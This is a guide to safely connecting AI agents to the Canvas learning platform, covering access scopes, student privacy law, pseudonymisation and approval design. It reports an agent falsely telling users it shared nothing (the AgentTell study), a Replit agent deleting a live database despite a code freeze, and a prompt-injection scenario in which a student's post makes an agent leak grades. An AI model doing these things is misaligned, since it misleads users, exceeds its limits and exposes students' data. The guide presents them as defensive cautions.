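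Instructure first told customers they didn't need to do anything. Federal Student Aid's *Technology Security Alert* (2026), from the US Department of Education, later relayed Instructure's recommendation to rotate API keys and the credentials for connected tools and single sign-on. Rotating a key means replacing it and cancelling the old one, so any stolen copy stops working. The alert also told schools to look for unusual access in their logs, especially between 25 April and 8 May. MOREnet's *Instructure/Canvas Security Incident* advised administrators to check when each developer key was last used and turn off the unused ones.

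Federal Student Aid also urged schools to require multi-factor authentication everywhere. This is good general advice, but a second login step would not have stopped the attack as Report URI describes it, because the worker had already logged in. Instructure has since required multi-factor authentication for Canvas administrators who sign in with a password, but the rule doesn't cover instructors, according to Instructure's *Canvas Release Notes* (2026).

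None of these accounts attributes the breach to a teaching agent, but agents also act through sessions and API credentials, often with more access than they need. Helme, who founded Report URI, names "over-scoped access" as one of the causes. His company sells protection against this type of attack, but his point doesn't depend on its products. A support worker's access was enough to extract data belonging to many institutions. A link-checking agent has the same problem on a much smaller scale if its token can open every message its owner has received.

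### Browser agents

Browser agents are the hardest to limit because they have no key or token of their own. Canvas receives the same clicks the teacher would make, so it can't block the agent from an operation without also blocking the teacher. Read-only access isn't practical either, since the page that shows an assignment also has the button for editing it. The browser may ask the user to confirm some steps, but its developer decides which ones.

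The best remedy is for the teacher to run the agent under a login with fewer permissions. She can set up a separate browser profile for the agent and sign in there with an account that has only the designer role in one course. Canvas then limits the agent to what that role allows. But she can still run the agent in her normal browser window when she is in a hurry. An institution can block agent browsers on the computers it manages, but not on her own laptop.

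### The least access for three jobs

The table shows how little access three common jobs need. It assumes that the agent has its own account and a scoped key.

| Job | What the agent can read | What it can change | When access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for broken links | Pages, modules and assignments in one course | Nothing | When it delivers its list |
| Rewrite a module | A sandbox copy of the module | Pages, assignments and modules in the sandbox | When the teacher copies the result across |
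| Move due dates | Assignments and all their dates in one course | Dates only | The same day |

The link check may not need an agent. Canvas has a Link Validation tool, which the University of Minnesota recommends for finding broken links. An agent could also find links that work but lead to the wrong page, such as last year's timetable. To do that, it needs read access to the course and to outside websites, but not to student information.

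Rewriting a module requires many write actions, so most of the protection comes from having the agent work in a sandbox. It can create, edit and delete pages there without limit. It doesn't need write access to the live course, because the teacher copies the finished module across herself.

The date change has to happen in the live course. Canvas's operation for editing an assignment can also change its instructions, points and published state, so permission to use it would be too broad. The API has a separate operation for changing the dates of many assignments at once, and an API key can be limited to that operation. An agent with this key could still move the wrong deadline, but it couldn't delete an assignment, send a message or enter a grade.

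Even this narrow job involves student data. In the earlier example of a teacher who had been ill, three students had disability extensions. To move their due dates correctly, the agent has to see that those dates differ from the rest of the class's, which reveals who has extra time.

### When to move from reading to writing

An agent should get write access only after it has used read access to produce a specific list of changes and the teacher has settled the doubtful cases. The teacher who had been ill, for example, would first decide what to do about the eight assignments that can't simply move by a week. If the agent had write access while it was still working out what to do, it could act on a wrong guess before she saw the question. Once the agent has write access, each proposed change still needs approval before it goes ahead.

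An administrator decides which write actions agents may perform at the institution, and can leave out grades and enrolments altogether. Within those limits, the teacher decides when an agent may write to her course. If a job affects other people's courses, their teachers or whoever is responsible for them should decide, even if the person making the request technically has the rights to change those courses.

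It is sensible to keep separate keys for reading and writing because of how Canvas handles scopes. If an administrator adds a write scope to an existing key, existing tokens don't gain it, and the program has to request a new token. If the administrator later removes the scope, every token from that key stops working, including those of teachers who were only reading. With separate keys, a teacher can authorise the writing key for an afternoon and then revoke her own authorisation, while the reading key stays in place.

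The person using an outside tool should be the one who grants it access. Some institutions used to run code that automatically accepted these tools' permission requests for their users. Instructure stopped this in May, so users now have to approve such requests themselves (Instructure, 2026).

### Whether read-only agents save enough time

A fair objection to a read-only agent is that it leaves the teacher with the tedious part of the job. How much this matters depends on the job. For the due dates, the teacher would have to enter 21 dates for the assignments that can move without a decision, which would take about ten minutes at half a minute each. Write access would save her those ten minutes, but not the time she spends deciding about the other assignments.

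The objection is much stronger for big mechanical jobs. If the library changes its web address and 300 links in a course stop working, a list of the broken links helps only a little, because correcting them by hand would take hours. This is a good case for giving the agent write access to pages, through an account that can open only that course. For new material, a sandbox preserves most of the time savings because the agent still builds the material.

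Tight limits can also backfire. If the approved agent can't do a job, or permission takes two weeks to arrive, a teacher may turn to a browser agent that can do anything she can. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but the risk is a good reason for an institution to grant narrow write access quickly.

### Why read-only access doesn't protect privacy

Read-only access prevents an agent from changing student records, but not from reading them. A read-only agent with a teacher's token may be able to open the gradebook, students' work and messages, and what it reads still goes to the company that runs the model. The documentation for the read-only server in Glama's directory says that the user's AI program controls what goes to the model provider.

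Planted text can also make a read-only agent leak data. If the agent can open web pages, a student's post could contain a hidden instruction to visit an address that includes another student's name and grade. If the agent followed it, whoever runs that website would receive the information, even though nothing in the course had changed. The attackers in the April Canvas breach also did their damage by copying data.

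A narrow key therefore has to limit reading as well as writing. A link-checking agent doesn't need grades, submissions or messages, so its key should leave out those scopes even though they only permit GET requests. Some jobs do need student data, but the law may restrict what an institution can share with the company behind the agent.

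## Keeping student records away from the agent

Most changes to a course need no student data. An agent can rewrite a page, build a quiz, reorder modules or repair links without knowing who is enrolled. The easiest way to protect students' records is therefore not to give the agent access to them. Privacy law matters mostly for tasks that require those records, such as grading or following up on missing work.

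Even some of those jobs need less data than they seem to. The teacher who had been ill wanted to move seven assignments, and three students had their own dates. Her agent could propose a rule, "add seven days to every date on these seven assignments", and an ordinary program could apply it. If the program reports only that it changed 21 dates, the model gets no information about whose dates they were.

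### Where student data gets out

The most obvious way for student records to reach the agent is in a file the teacher uploads. Canvas's gradebook export contains students' names and ID numbers as well as their scores, so a teacher who uploads it to ask which assignment was hardest also sends the class list. Hidden columns in spreadsheets and old comments in Word documents can also contain student information.

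An agent's tools can fetch the same data even if no one uploads it. If a teacher asks who hasn't handed in Assignment 3, the software may fetch every student's submission status and pass it all to the model, including the records of students who did hand it in. This data normally stays in the conversation, so the software sends it to the model again with each later request.

A browser agent may read an open page's underlying code as well as its visible text, and that code can contain details the teacher hasn't scrolled to or can't see.

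Finally, the provider may keep logs of what it receives to fix faults, check for abuse or train models. The program on the teacher's computer may also keep a log. Deleting a conversation from the chat window may not delete these copies.

Messages need particular care because they can include medical circumstances, disability accommodations and allegations of sexual assault, as 404 Media's *'The Biggest Student Data Privacy Disaster in History'* pointed out after the May 2026 breach of Canvas. A teacher who lets an agent sort her inbox may be sharing all of these.

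### What FERPA protects

In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) applies to schools and universities that receive money from Department of Education programmes. The Department's *FERPA*, the official text of the regulations, defines education records as those directly related to a student and maintained by the institution or someone acting for it. A score or a submitted essay fits this definition, but a syllabus or a bank of quiz questions doesn't, because it isn't about any particular student.

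A teacher's private notes are exempt while she uses them only as a memory aid and nobody but a temporary substitute can see them. UW–Madison's *FERPA and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* applies this exemption to AI summaries of meetings. A summary that only one person views is a private note, but it becomes an education record once the host shares it or uploads it to a shared system. By the same reasoning, an agent that files a teacher's notes about a struggling student in a shared folder could turn them into a record that the student has a right to see.

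FERPA restricts the disclosure of personally identifiable information from these records. This information includes names, addresses, student numbers and dates of birth. Deleting the name is not always enough, because the definition also covers any information that is "linked or linkable to a specific student" and would let a reasonable person in the school community, with no personal knowledge of the circumstances, identify that student with reasonable certainty.

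Disclosure includes permitting access to records by any means, including electronic. A teacher who gives an outside agent a token that opens her gradebook may have disclosed the records in it before the agent reads any of them.

An institution can disclose records if it has signed and dated consent that specifies the records, the purpose and who will receive them. A parent gives consent, or the student does once she turns 18 or attends a college or university. This works for one reference letter, but for a class of 30 the teacher would need 30 consents, and a single refusal would mean removing that student's data from everything the agent reads.

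### The school official exception

Institutions usually share records with software companies under a different provision, which allows disclosure without consent to "school officials". According to the Federal Register's *Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (2008), the Department amended the rules to include contractors and other outside parties that perform outsourced services. A company has to meet these conditions:

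- It performs a service for which the institution would otherwise use employees.
- The institution has direct control over how the company uses and maintains the records.
- The company uses the records only for the purpose for which it received them. It can't pass them on without consent, except on the institution's behalf and within the same rules.
- The institution has determined that the company has a legitimate educational interest in the records. It must use reasonable methods to keep the company away from other records.

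EdLaw's *Disclosure conditions, the school-official exception, and redisclosure*, an unofficial copy of the rules as they stood on 1 September 2026, still includes the direct-control and reasonable-methods conditions. Institutions that use the exception must also tell students or parents each year how they decide who counts as a school official.

An agent that drafts feedback on essays could meet the first condition, because teachers and assistants normally do that work. The last condition is harder to meet if the agent's token gives it all of a teacher's access, because the agent has an educational interest in this term's essays but probably not in the grades from every course she has taught since 2019.

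### Why a personal chatbot account usually fails

When a teacher signs up for a chatbot herself, the agreement is between her and the company. Her university can't find out who has read the logs or order the company to delete a conversation, so it lacks direct control even if the company behaves well. Consumer terms often also let the company train models on conversations unless the user opts out, and training a commercial model goes beyond the teacher's purpose in sharing the records. Paying for the account doesn't help, because the university still isn't a party to the agreement.

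The regulations don't require a written contract under the school official exception, although they do require one when an outside organisation carries out a study for the institution. An institution could in theory establish direct control over a company in some other way, but it is hard to see how it could do so without an agreement.

A contract for an agent should therefore settle what a personal account leaves open:

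- It lists the records the agent may read and the tasks it may use them for.
- It forbids training on the records and any other reuse.
- It binds every subcontractor, including the company that runs the model. Canvas's agent ran on an Anthropic model in March 2026, so an agreement that covered only Instructure's own staff would leave a gap.
- It sets how long the company keeps prompts, replies and logs, and requires it to delete them when the institution asks.
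- It lets the institution check compliance and obtain copies when a student asks to see her records.
- It requires the company to report any exposure to the institution promptly.

UW–Madison prohibits staff from sharing FERPA data with a generative AI tool unless the tool has been through an appropriate review. It generally approves the meeting summarisers built into Zoom and Webex, but the head of each unit still decides whether staff may use them and in which meetings. This is a sensible approach for agents too, because a tool that is safe for scheduling may not be suitable for a meeting about misconduct.

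### Children under 13 and New York's stricter rules

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to commercial online services that collect personal information from children under 13. It puts duties on the company, whereas FERPA puts them on the school. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published an amended COPPA rule in April 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of it.

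Under the amended rule, a company needs separate parental consent before it discloses a child's information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. In its explanation of the rule, the FTC says that disclosure for training AI is not integral. Companies must also have a written security programme and a written retention policy, and they can't keep children's data indefinitely.

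The FTC's guidance has long allowed schools to consent on parents' behalf if the company uses the data only for education. The FTC proposed adding this to the rule but left it out in 2025 because the Department of Education was planning changes to FERPA, so schools that consent for parents still rely on guidance.

COPPA covers information collected from a child, so it may apply to only some uses of a teacher's agent. The rule probably applies if an LMS collects a nine-year-old's discussion post and passes it to an AI company, but it may not if the teacher types the same child's reading score into a chatbot, although FERPA still does.

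State laws can be stricter. Section 2-d of New York's Education Law, which covers the state's public schools but not its universities, requires a company that receives student data to have a contract that includes a data security and privacy plan. The company must encrypt the data and can't sell it or use it for marketing, or for anything the contract doesn't authorise. The state's regulations count click-through terms as a contract, so the law still applies to a free tool when a teacher has only clicked "I agree".

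### What the GDPR requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person, whether or not it is part of a formal student record. In the 2017 *Nowak* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes a candidate's written exam answers and the examiner's comments on them. The United Kingdom kept very similar rules after leaving the EU.

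The data minimisation principle in Article 5 limits an institution to the personal data necessary for its purpose. The institution would struggle to justify giving the gradebook to an agent whose job is to repair links, even if no data ever leaked. Asking which data a job needs is therefore a legal duty as well as good practice.

Under Article 28, a company that handles data on an institution's behalf needs a binding contract. The company may act only on the institution's documented instructions, must keep the data secure and confidential, and needs authorisation before it brings in another processor. It must delete or return the data when the service ends, and the institution can audit the company. A company that trains its own models on the data for its own purposes goes beyond those instructions and needs a separate legal basis for that use.

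Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people. In it, the institution describes what it plans to do, why this is necessary and how it will reduce the risks. Letting agents read disability accommodations and grades across a whole university would very likely require an assessment, while letting them edit public course pages probably wouldn't. Processing health information also needs its own legal ground under Article 9. The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for some uses of AI in education.

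Pseudonymisation replaces names with codes that can be linked back to people using a separate key. The GDPR treats this as a safeguard, but doesn't exempt the data from its rules. The data remains personal for the institution because it holds the key. In September 2025, the Court of Justice accepted in *EDPS v SRB* that the same data might not be personal for a recipient with no reasonable way to identify anyone. How well a tool disguises students' identities can therefore affect whether the recipient is handling personal data, as well as the risk to students.

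### How canvas-mcp disguises students

The open-source server canvas-mcp connects an AI assistant to Canvas through MCP and includes serious measures to pseudonymise student data. According to its guide for educators, the server can replace "John Smith" with a code such as "Student_abc123" before the AI processes the data. It also masks email addresses and filters personal details out of posts and submissions. Each student always gets the same code, so the assistant can follow a student's progress from one assignment to the next.

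The teacher still has to know who "Student_abc123" is. Glama's *create_student_anonymization_map* describes a tool that writes a file matching each code to a real student and saves it on her computer. Anyone who gets the file can identify the student behind every code in the course.

Glama's *Canvas MCP* (2026), a review of version 1.0.5 that appears to be machine-written, describes how the server makes its codes with SHA-256, a standard hash function that turns any input into a fixed-length string. The server also removes text that looks like an email address, phone number or social security number. It keeps real Canvas user IDs because the assistant needs them for later API calls, such as sending a message to the right student. A machine-written review can be wrong about code, but the project's own to-do list, Glama's *Canvas MCP Server Development TODO*, also mentions that user IDs are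 preserved.

Keeping the IDs undermines the codes because Canvas puts user IDs in web addresses, so someone with access to the course can often match an ID to a name in a few clicks. The AI company can't do that from the ID alone, but it could with a user list from elsewhere.

The review also found that a user can switch off the disguise in a settings file and that the server's separate feature for running code bypasses it. That feature could otherwise be good for privacy, because it can process 90 submissions on the teacher's computer and return only a summary to the model. The review estimates that the model would then receive 3,500 tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 1.35 million. But if the code prints students' names in its summary, the model receives them undisguised.

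The Canvas MCP guide says that "all data stays on your machine". This can be true only of the server, because the guide tells teachers to connect the server to Claude Desktop, and Claude runs on remote computers.

By May 2026 the project had reached version 1.3.0, according to Drio's *canvas-mcp MCP server*. The developer may have fixed some of these problems, so an institution should check the code of the version it plans to install, especially what goes into each hash and whether user IDs still reach the model.

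### Matching a hash back to a student

A hash function is designed so that nobody can work backwards from the output to the input. That protects a long random password but not a student ID, because there are few enough IDs to try them all.

Suppose a university has 40,000 Canvas users, and a program hashes each user ID and keeps the first eight characters as the student's code. Someone who wants to identify a student from a code can hash all 40,000 IDs and look for the code in the results. At a million hashes a second, a modest speed for a laptop, this takes 0.04 seconds. If she doesn't know which IDs are in use, she can try every number up to ten million in ten seconds.

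Shortening the hash doesn't hide students' identities either. SHA-256 output is usually written with 16 different characters, so an eight-character code has about 4.3 billion possible values. The chance that any of the other 39,999 users shares a particular student's code is about 1 in 107,000, so nearly every code matches only one ID. If the program hashes names instead of IDs, someone with a class list can identify students the same way.

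Adding a random value, called a salt, doesn't help if the attacker can get it, because she can include it in her calculation. The program needs a secret key that stays with the institution. brightspaceR's *Privacy compliance* describes a Brightspace tool that uses such a key in a method called HMAC. Without the key, an outsider can't calculate the codes, however short the list of students. Canvas MCP's guide doesn't mention a key, and anyone can read the method because the source code is public.

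### Students who can be identified without a name

A better hash protects only the code, and the rest of the record can still identify the student. An essay about moving from Kabul to Ohio at twelve may point to one person in the class, even if it is unsigned. Pattern-matching doesn't catch this, because nothing in the essay looks like a phone number or an email address. It also misses ordinary names, such as a sister's or a former teacher's.

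Accommodations can identify people just as easily. If 5% of the students in a course of 240 have extra time, that is 12 students, or one or two in each of eight sections. A record showing the section, the extra time and a submission on a particular date could easily fit only one student. Only one student in the whole course may have a braille exam paper.

brightspaceR deals with free text by dropping comments entirely, along with names and email addresses. That works for a tool that looks for trends in grades. An agent that helps mark essays can't do it, because the essay is the very thing it needs to read.

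### Does "FERPA-compliant" mean anything?

Glama's *Canvas MCP Server*, a description of canvas-mcp, claims that the program's treatment of student data provides "Complete FERPA compliance". FERPA imposes duties on institutions, so no program can comply on its own. A program could still produce data that an institution may share freely, in two possible ways.

An institution can release records without consent after it removes all personally identifiable information. It must also reasonably determine that nobody can identify a student from the data, even with other reasonably available information. According to the review, canvas-mcp leaves in the user ID and most of what a student writes, so its output doesn't meet this test.

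The regulations separately allow an institution to release student-level data with a code attached to each record. This exception is only for education research, which doesn't include everyday teaching. The code must not be based on personal information, but canvas-mcp derives its codes from the student's details. The institution also must not reveal how it generates the codes, and it can't guarantee that secrecy when the program is open source.

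A teacher could still use the server lawfully if her institution had an agreement with the AI company that met the school official conditions. Pseudonymisation would then be a useful extra precaution, because fewer people at the company would see a name beside a grade. A description such as "reduces the student data sent to the model" would be more accurate. The same caution applies to another Canvas server that Glama lists, which offers pseudonymisation as an optional "FERPA mode".

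The review makes the opposite mistake about the law. It calls the server's lack of an access log a FERPA violation, saying that FERPA requires institutions to keep such logs for at least three years. The regulations do require a record of many disclosures, but not of disclosures to school officials. Institutions must keep any required record for as long as they keep the student's records. An access log is still worth having for other reasons.

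### Browser assistants that sent grades from Canvas

A browser assistant reads the page after Canvas has filled in the names, so disguising the data in an API connection doesn't hide the names from it. In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) tested what data ten Chrome extensions of this kind send: Sider, Monica, ChatGPT for Google, Merlin, MaxAI, Perplexity, Harpa, Wiseone, TinaMind and a small extension called Copilot.

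The researchers tested each assistant on 20 websites, for 200 tests in all. Ten of the sites, including Canvas, required a login. The researchers signed in with their own accounts, opened a page with personal information, asked the assistant to summarise it, and then asked a question about it. Software between the browser and the internet recorded what each assistant sent.

On Canvas, seven of the ten assistants answered with the relevant details, while Perplexity, Wiseone and TinaMind missed some. The researchers found that assistants had sent assessment scores, exam performance and overall grades to their companies' servers. Harpa collected the full page code on all 20 sites, although it was listed in the Chrome store as not collecting user data. Merlin also collected what users typed into forms, which on a teacher's screen might include an unfinished comment about a student.

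Perplexity's extension did better because it sent the page's address to the company's server, which fetched the page without the user's login. For a private Canvas page, the server would get only what a logged-out visitor sees.

As far as the researchers could tell, none of the extensions monitored ordinary browsing in the background. They collected the Canvas page after the tester asked for a summary. A teacher who had one installed but never used it on Canvas would probably not have sent her gradebook this way.

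Vekaria and colleagues call the collection of academic records a violation of FERPA. That is too strong for their own experiment, because FERPA limits what institutions disclose, and a student who shows her own grades to an assistant isn't acting for her university. A teacher who asks the same assistant to summarise a gradebook is acting for the university, and the page contains the whole class's grades. In WZID's *Cheating beyond ChatGPT*, Vekaria later called the collection "a risk under FERPA", which is more accurate.

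WZID dates the tests to late 2024, and the companies may have changed their extensions since. The version that Vekaria and colleagues published at a security conference in August 2025 covers nine assistants. UC Davis' article about the study, *Big Help or Big Brother?*, lists all the original ten except Wiseone. Vekaria told WZID that browsers with built-in agents carry at least similar risks.

Research on those newer products supports him. *SPILLage* (2026) tested three commercial agents with ten shopping requests that included personal background. Perplexity's Comet repeatedly pasted large parts of the conversation, including trauma history, medication and details of the user's employer, into other companies' search boxes. Perplexity's extension was the most private in the earlier study, so a company's privacy record with one product does not reliably predict its record with the next.

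An agent's own account of whether it kept the data private isn't reliable either. *AgentTell* (2026) examined what a website can learn from an agent's behaviour, such as which page it opens. In one test, Claude opened a guide for Premium subscribers and then told the user it hadn't shared the name of her plan, although the website's log included the request for the Premium guide. Of 4,663 sessions that leaked something, 34.5% (about 1,600) ended with the agent explicitly and wrongly telling the user that it had disclosed nothing.

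Neither study shows whether the older extensions still send grades from Canvas. A teacher can avoid this risk by opening Canvas in a separate browser profile with no extensions. This also protects her from fake extensions. Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher (2025), in *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions*, found that criminals publish extensions that pose as AI tools and secretly take users' data.

### Sorting ten common items

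In the table, "may upload" means the item contains no student data, so a teacher can give it to any AI tool her institution allows. "Only under contract" means the item may be uploaded only if the institution's agreement with the company meets the conditions above and covers this kind of record. "Never" is stricter than the law. FERPA would allow a contractor to read an accommodation letter, for example, but an agent working on a course has no good reason to read one.

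| Item | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Syllabus | May upload | It describes the course, not the students. |
| Quiz bank without students' answers | May upload | It isn't related to any student. |
| Share of 200 students who got each question right | May upload | The group is large and the figures describe no individual. |
| Class list | Only under contract | It shows who is taking the course. |
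| Gradebook export | Only under contract | It links names and ID numbers to scores. |
| Essays with the names removed | Only under contract | The content can identify the writer. |
| Discussion thread | Only under contract | Students name themselves and each other. |
| Accommodation letter | Never | The agent needs the new deadline, not the disability. |
| Private message from a student | Never | It may describe illness, a dispute or an assault. |
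| File matching codes to names | Never | It undoes the pseudonymisation. |

Some of these decisions depend on the circumstances. Quiz statistics for a class of 200 are safe to share, but in a seminar of six, "one student failed" may let classmates work out who. A quiz bank raises no privacy problem, but if the questions are for next week's exam, the teacher should keep them out of any tool that might store or reuse them.

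The class list is the hardest case to decide. FERPA lets institutions designate names and enrolment status as "directory information", which they can release without consent. But students can opt out, and the teacher may not know who has. The designation also doesn't cover a grade or an extension listed beside the name.

A contract doesn't mean the agent should get the whole file. If a teacher wants help spotting assignments with unusually low scores, she can copy the score columns into a new spreadsheet and leave out the names, ID numbers and sections. Copying is safer than hiding the other columns, because the agent can read hidden columns.

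## Approving a change and reviewing it before students see it

Once an agent can write to a course, people have two chances to stop a mistake before it reaches students. The teacher can reject the write action before it runs, and somebody can check the finished material before publishing it. The two decisions require different information. Before approving a new quiz, the teacher needs to know that it will go into the right module of the right course and stay hidden, but she can check the answer key later, before publishing the quiz.

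A teacher can approve a change quickly if she will review it again before students see it, because an unpublished quiz with a wrong answer harms nobody. But messages and edits to published pages can reach students immediately. Approval is then the only check, so she has to review the material properly before approving it.

### How Canvas asks for approval

In March 2026 Instructure redesigned the screen where users approve the IgniteAI Agent's actions. It planned to release the new version on 23 March and postponed it to 25 March. The release notes from Instructure describe these steps:

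1. The screen shows the draft and its location, and the teacher chooses Approve or Reject.
2. She can also copy the draft, for example to paste it into a different page herself.
3. If the action would replace existing content, a warning appears and she has to choose Cancel, Overwrite or Close.
4. After an approved action, the screen shows a summary of what the Agent completed.

This is a decent design. Showing the location gives the teacher a chance to notice that the Agent has picked last spring's course, and the overwrite warning makes her decide separately about losing existing text. But the notes don't mention a comparison between the old and new text, so a teacher could learn that she is about to replace her syllabus without seeing which sentences will disappear. They also don't mention showing her how many students are affected or whether students can already see the page.

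After approving a change, she should check the item itself, not only the summary. Instructure's *What IgniteAI Agent can't do* warns that the Agent's changes may not appear until the user refreshes the page. She should wait for the summary before refreshing so that she doesn't interrupt the task.

How a teacher phrases a request also affects what she gets to approve. Instructure's *How to write a great prompt for IgniteAI Agent* recommends splitting complex work into steps. In its example, the teacher first asks which students haven't submitted the Stoichiometry assignment, then asks the Agent to send them a reminder. The first request only reads data, so she can check the list of names before the Agent writes any message.

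### What the request should contain

*User authorized actions* (2025), from Amazon Web Services' Cloudscape Design System, offers advice for designers of AI tools that need a user's permission to act. It recommends that a request describe the change and its possible consequences, list each affected item with a unique identifier and a link, and show whether the user can reverse the change. The button should name the action, such as "Delete". If the user declines, the tool should explain how to do the job by hand.

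For a course, the approval request also needs to show how the change will affect students. In an earlier example, a teacher asked an agent to add a lab-safety rule to her syllabus, and the agent had to replace the whole page to do it. A useful approval request for that change might contain the following.

| What the request shows | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | The page "Syllabus" in Biology 101, autumn 2026, with a link |
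| Exact text before and after | Adds "Wear goggles in every lab session"; removes one link, "Book a lab place" |
| Number of items | One page |
| Visibility | Published, so students see the edit on saving |
| Effect on students | 86 students get a new rule and lose the booking link; no dates or grades change |
| Way back | Restore the previous version of the page |

The second row shows the mistake, since nobody asked the agent to remove the booking link. Ordinary software should produce this comparison by checking the old text against the new. If the model describes the change itself, it may write "added the safety rule" and omit the link's removal because it has not detected the removal.

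UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture for people who program their own agents, gives a similar example for a make-up quiz in Canvas. The request specifies the course, the quiz, the one student who will take it, and opening and closing times 50 minutes apart. It also includes a fingerprint of the questions, a short code that changes if anyone edits them, and lists two conditions that must still hold when the quiz goes out: nobody has attempted it, and it isn't published yet.

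Those conditions matter because a course can change while a request is waiting. Suppose a teacher approves a new version of the syllabus at two o'clock, but the agent doesn't save it until ten past. If a colleague corrects the exam room on that page in between, the agent's version will overwrite the correction. In the lecture's design, the software checks the conditions again immediately before acting. If anything has changed, it stops and prepares a new request. The sample approval also expires after 15 minutes and works only once.

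The lecture also rules out treating silence as permission when nobody is available to approve an action. An agent that runs overnight has no teacher at the screen, so its builder has to make it stop wherever it needs approval. A built-in approval prompt can also miss some actions. If a coding agent writes a script that calls the Canvas API, the agent's permission rules may cover running the script but not the individual changes the script makes in Canvas.

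### One action, one plan or one batch

In the simplest arrangement, the agent asks the teacher to approve each write action separately. She sees each change in detail, and a rejection stops only that change. For a job with many steps, though, she never sees the whole result at once. She might approve five good pages for a module without noticing that the plan had no quiz. If she rejects the fourth step, the agent has already carried out the first three.

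Approving a plan solves this problem by putting all the steps on one screen. Kaseya's *July 3, 2026 SaaS Alerts release notes* (2026) describe this change in an AI assistant for IT administrators. The assistant used to ask for separate approvals when one step depended on another, such as registering an application and then generating a password for it. It now lists every step, with the organisation each one affects, and asks once. The steps in building an LMS module depend on each other in much the same way, because the module's pages and quizzes are of little use until the module exists.

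But a plan can be too vague to approve. "Create a five-question quiz on enzymes" describes a goal, and the teacher can't judge questions that the agent hasn't written yet. UT Austin's rule is that an approval covers one exact change, never a goal, so the agent should write all the text first and attach it to the plan.

If that would be too much to read at once, the teacher can approve an outline and then the finished text. *An AI Factory for Technology Education* (Hernandez, Amado-Salvatierra and Hernandez Rizzardini, 2026) describes a system that writes guides to AI tools this way. A person approves the outline, the agent writes the entire guide, and the person approves or returns it. Between the two reviews, the agent may ask at most one question, which limits interruptions but means it settles minor details by default.

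Batch approval covers the same operation on many items, such as adding a sentence to 40 pages. It saves the most time but is also the easiest way to spread one mistake. It works best when the change is identical everywhere and the request lists every item. Unusual items should be reviewed separately, because checking three typical pages won't show a teacher what happened on an unusual one. One product can use more than one approval method. Sanity, which makes software for managing website content, already had an approval step for its agent's bulk edits when it added confirmation of individual changes in April 2026 (*Inline confirmation dialogs, Slack improvements, and bug fixes*, 2026).

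### Matching the control to the consequences

An agent that asks for approval of every action can take longer to supervise than doing the work by hand, and people may stop reading its requests. The lecture from UT Austin therefore sorts actions into five tiers by how serious and how reversible their effects are. The lecture's examples come mostly from programming, so the table keeps its tiers and default controls and adds examples from a course.

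| Tier | Example in a course | Default control |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Read a page or list the modules | Automatic, with a limited credential |
| Local and reversible | Edit a page in the teacher's own sandbox | Automatic, with a record of differences and a clean-up |
| Shared and reversible | Add an unpublished page to a course with several teachers | Notify people, and act under an identifiable account |
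| External and consequential | Send a message, post a grade or move a published deadline | A person approves the exact change |
| Irreversible or destructive | Delete a quiz that students have already taken | Two people approve, or one uses an emergency procedure with extra logging and a later review |

The same operation can belong in different tiers. Changing the due date of an unpublished assignment affects nobody yet, but the same change on the morning of the deadline affects the whole class. A program that sorts actions only by name would treat the two alike, so it also has to check the date, whether the assignment is published, and whether any students have already submitted work.

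Some changes that look small are hard to undo. Tufts University warns its teachers that they can't easily roll back Canvas's new peer-review system once they have used it in an assignment. Switching on a feature like that deserves more care than rewriting a long page that students can't see.

The top tier exists because of cases like the one from July 2025 that the lecture describes. An agent on Replit, a platform for building software, erased a live database with records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, although its user had repeatedly told it that the code was frozen. The data was recoverable, but no person had seen the exact operation before it ran, and the agent used the same credential for its test system and the real one.

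### Labels on MCP tools

The MCP specification lets a server label each of its tools, which helps an outside agent that connects through MCP decide when to ask for approval. The label `readOnlyHint` means that the tool doesn't change anything, and `destructiveHint` means that it may delete or overwrite something. If a server leaves the labels out, the default is to assume that the tool can make changes and may be destructive. The agent's software can use the labels to run read-only tools automatically and ask for approval before running the others.

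These labels are only hints, as their names indicate. The server's developer writes them, and nothing in MCP checks them against what the tool does. A developer might label a tool as read-only by mistake, or forget to change the label after adding a write function. The developer of a malicious server could mislabel a tool on purpose. The specification therefore tells developers to treat labels as untrustworthy unless they trust the server.

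Even an accurate label can mislead a teacher. Sending a message to 200 students only adds something, so a developer could correctly label that tool as non-destructive, but nobody can unsend the message. A label also applies to every use of a tool, so "update assignment" has the same label whether the agent is correcting a comma or moving the deadline. The labels are good enough for deciding which prompts to show, but preventing a write action requires a credential that doesn't allow it.

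### Published and unpublished items

Approving a change is a separate decision from publishing it, which makes it visible to students. If an agent creates every new item as unpublished, the teacher can approve the work in stages and publish it when it is ready.

It is risky to assume the agent does this. St. Petersburg College's *Ignite AI in Action Using the Prompt Library and Writing Effective Prompts* suggests telling Canvas's agent whether the output should be a draft or take effect immediately. That is worth doing, but the model may not follow the instruction. An institution that runs its own MCP server can do better by having the server set every new item to unpublished, regardless of the model's request.

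Leaving items unpublished by default protects only new ones. When someone edits a published page in Canvas and saves it, students see the new text immediately, because Canvas keeps no separate draft of a published page. The same applies to the due date of a published assignment. In Canvas's older quiz tool, however, changes to the questions in a published quiz stay hidden until the teacher saves the quiz itself.

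Other systems have their own rules, and vendors change them. A teacher can take a few minutes to test how her system handles edits. She publishes a test page in a course with no students, changes a word, saves it and looks at the page as a student would. Canvas has a Student View for this. She can then repeat the test with the agent making the edit.

If a teacher unpublishes the page while the agent works on it, students who follow a link to it will find it missing. On the night before an exam, that could be worse than finding a slightly outdated version. Canvas also doesn't let teachers unpublish an assignment once students have submitted work.

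### Where to prepare changes to live pages

For a single page, a duplicate is usually enough. Canvas can copy a page within the same course, and the copy starts out unpublished, so the agent can edit it while students continue to read the original. Once the teacher is satisfied, she should paste the new text into the original page rather than publish the copy. Otherwise, existing links in the course would still lead to the old version, and students might find both.

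A larger job belongs in a sandbox course, where the teacher can see the pages in their final order and click through them, which she can't do from a series of approval prompts. But she then has to copy the result into the live course. If a colleague has changed the live course in the meantime, copying everything could undo that work or create duplicates.

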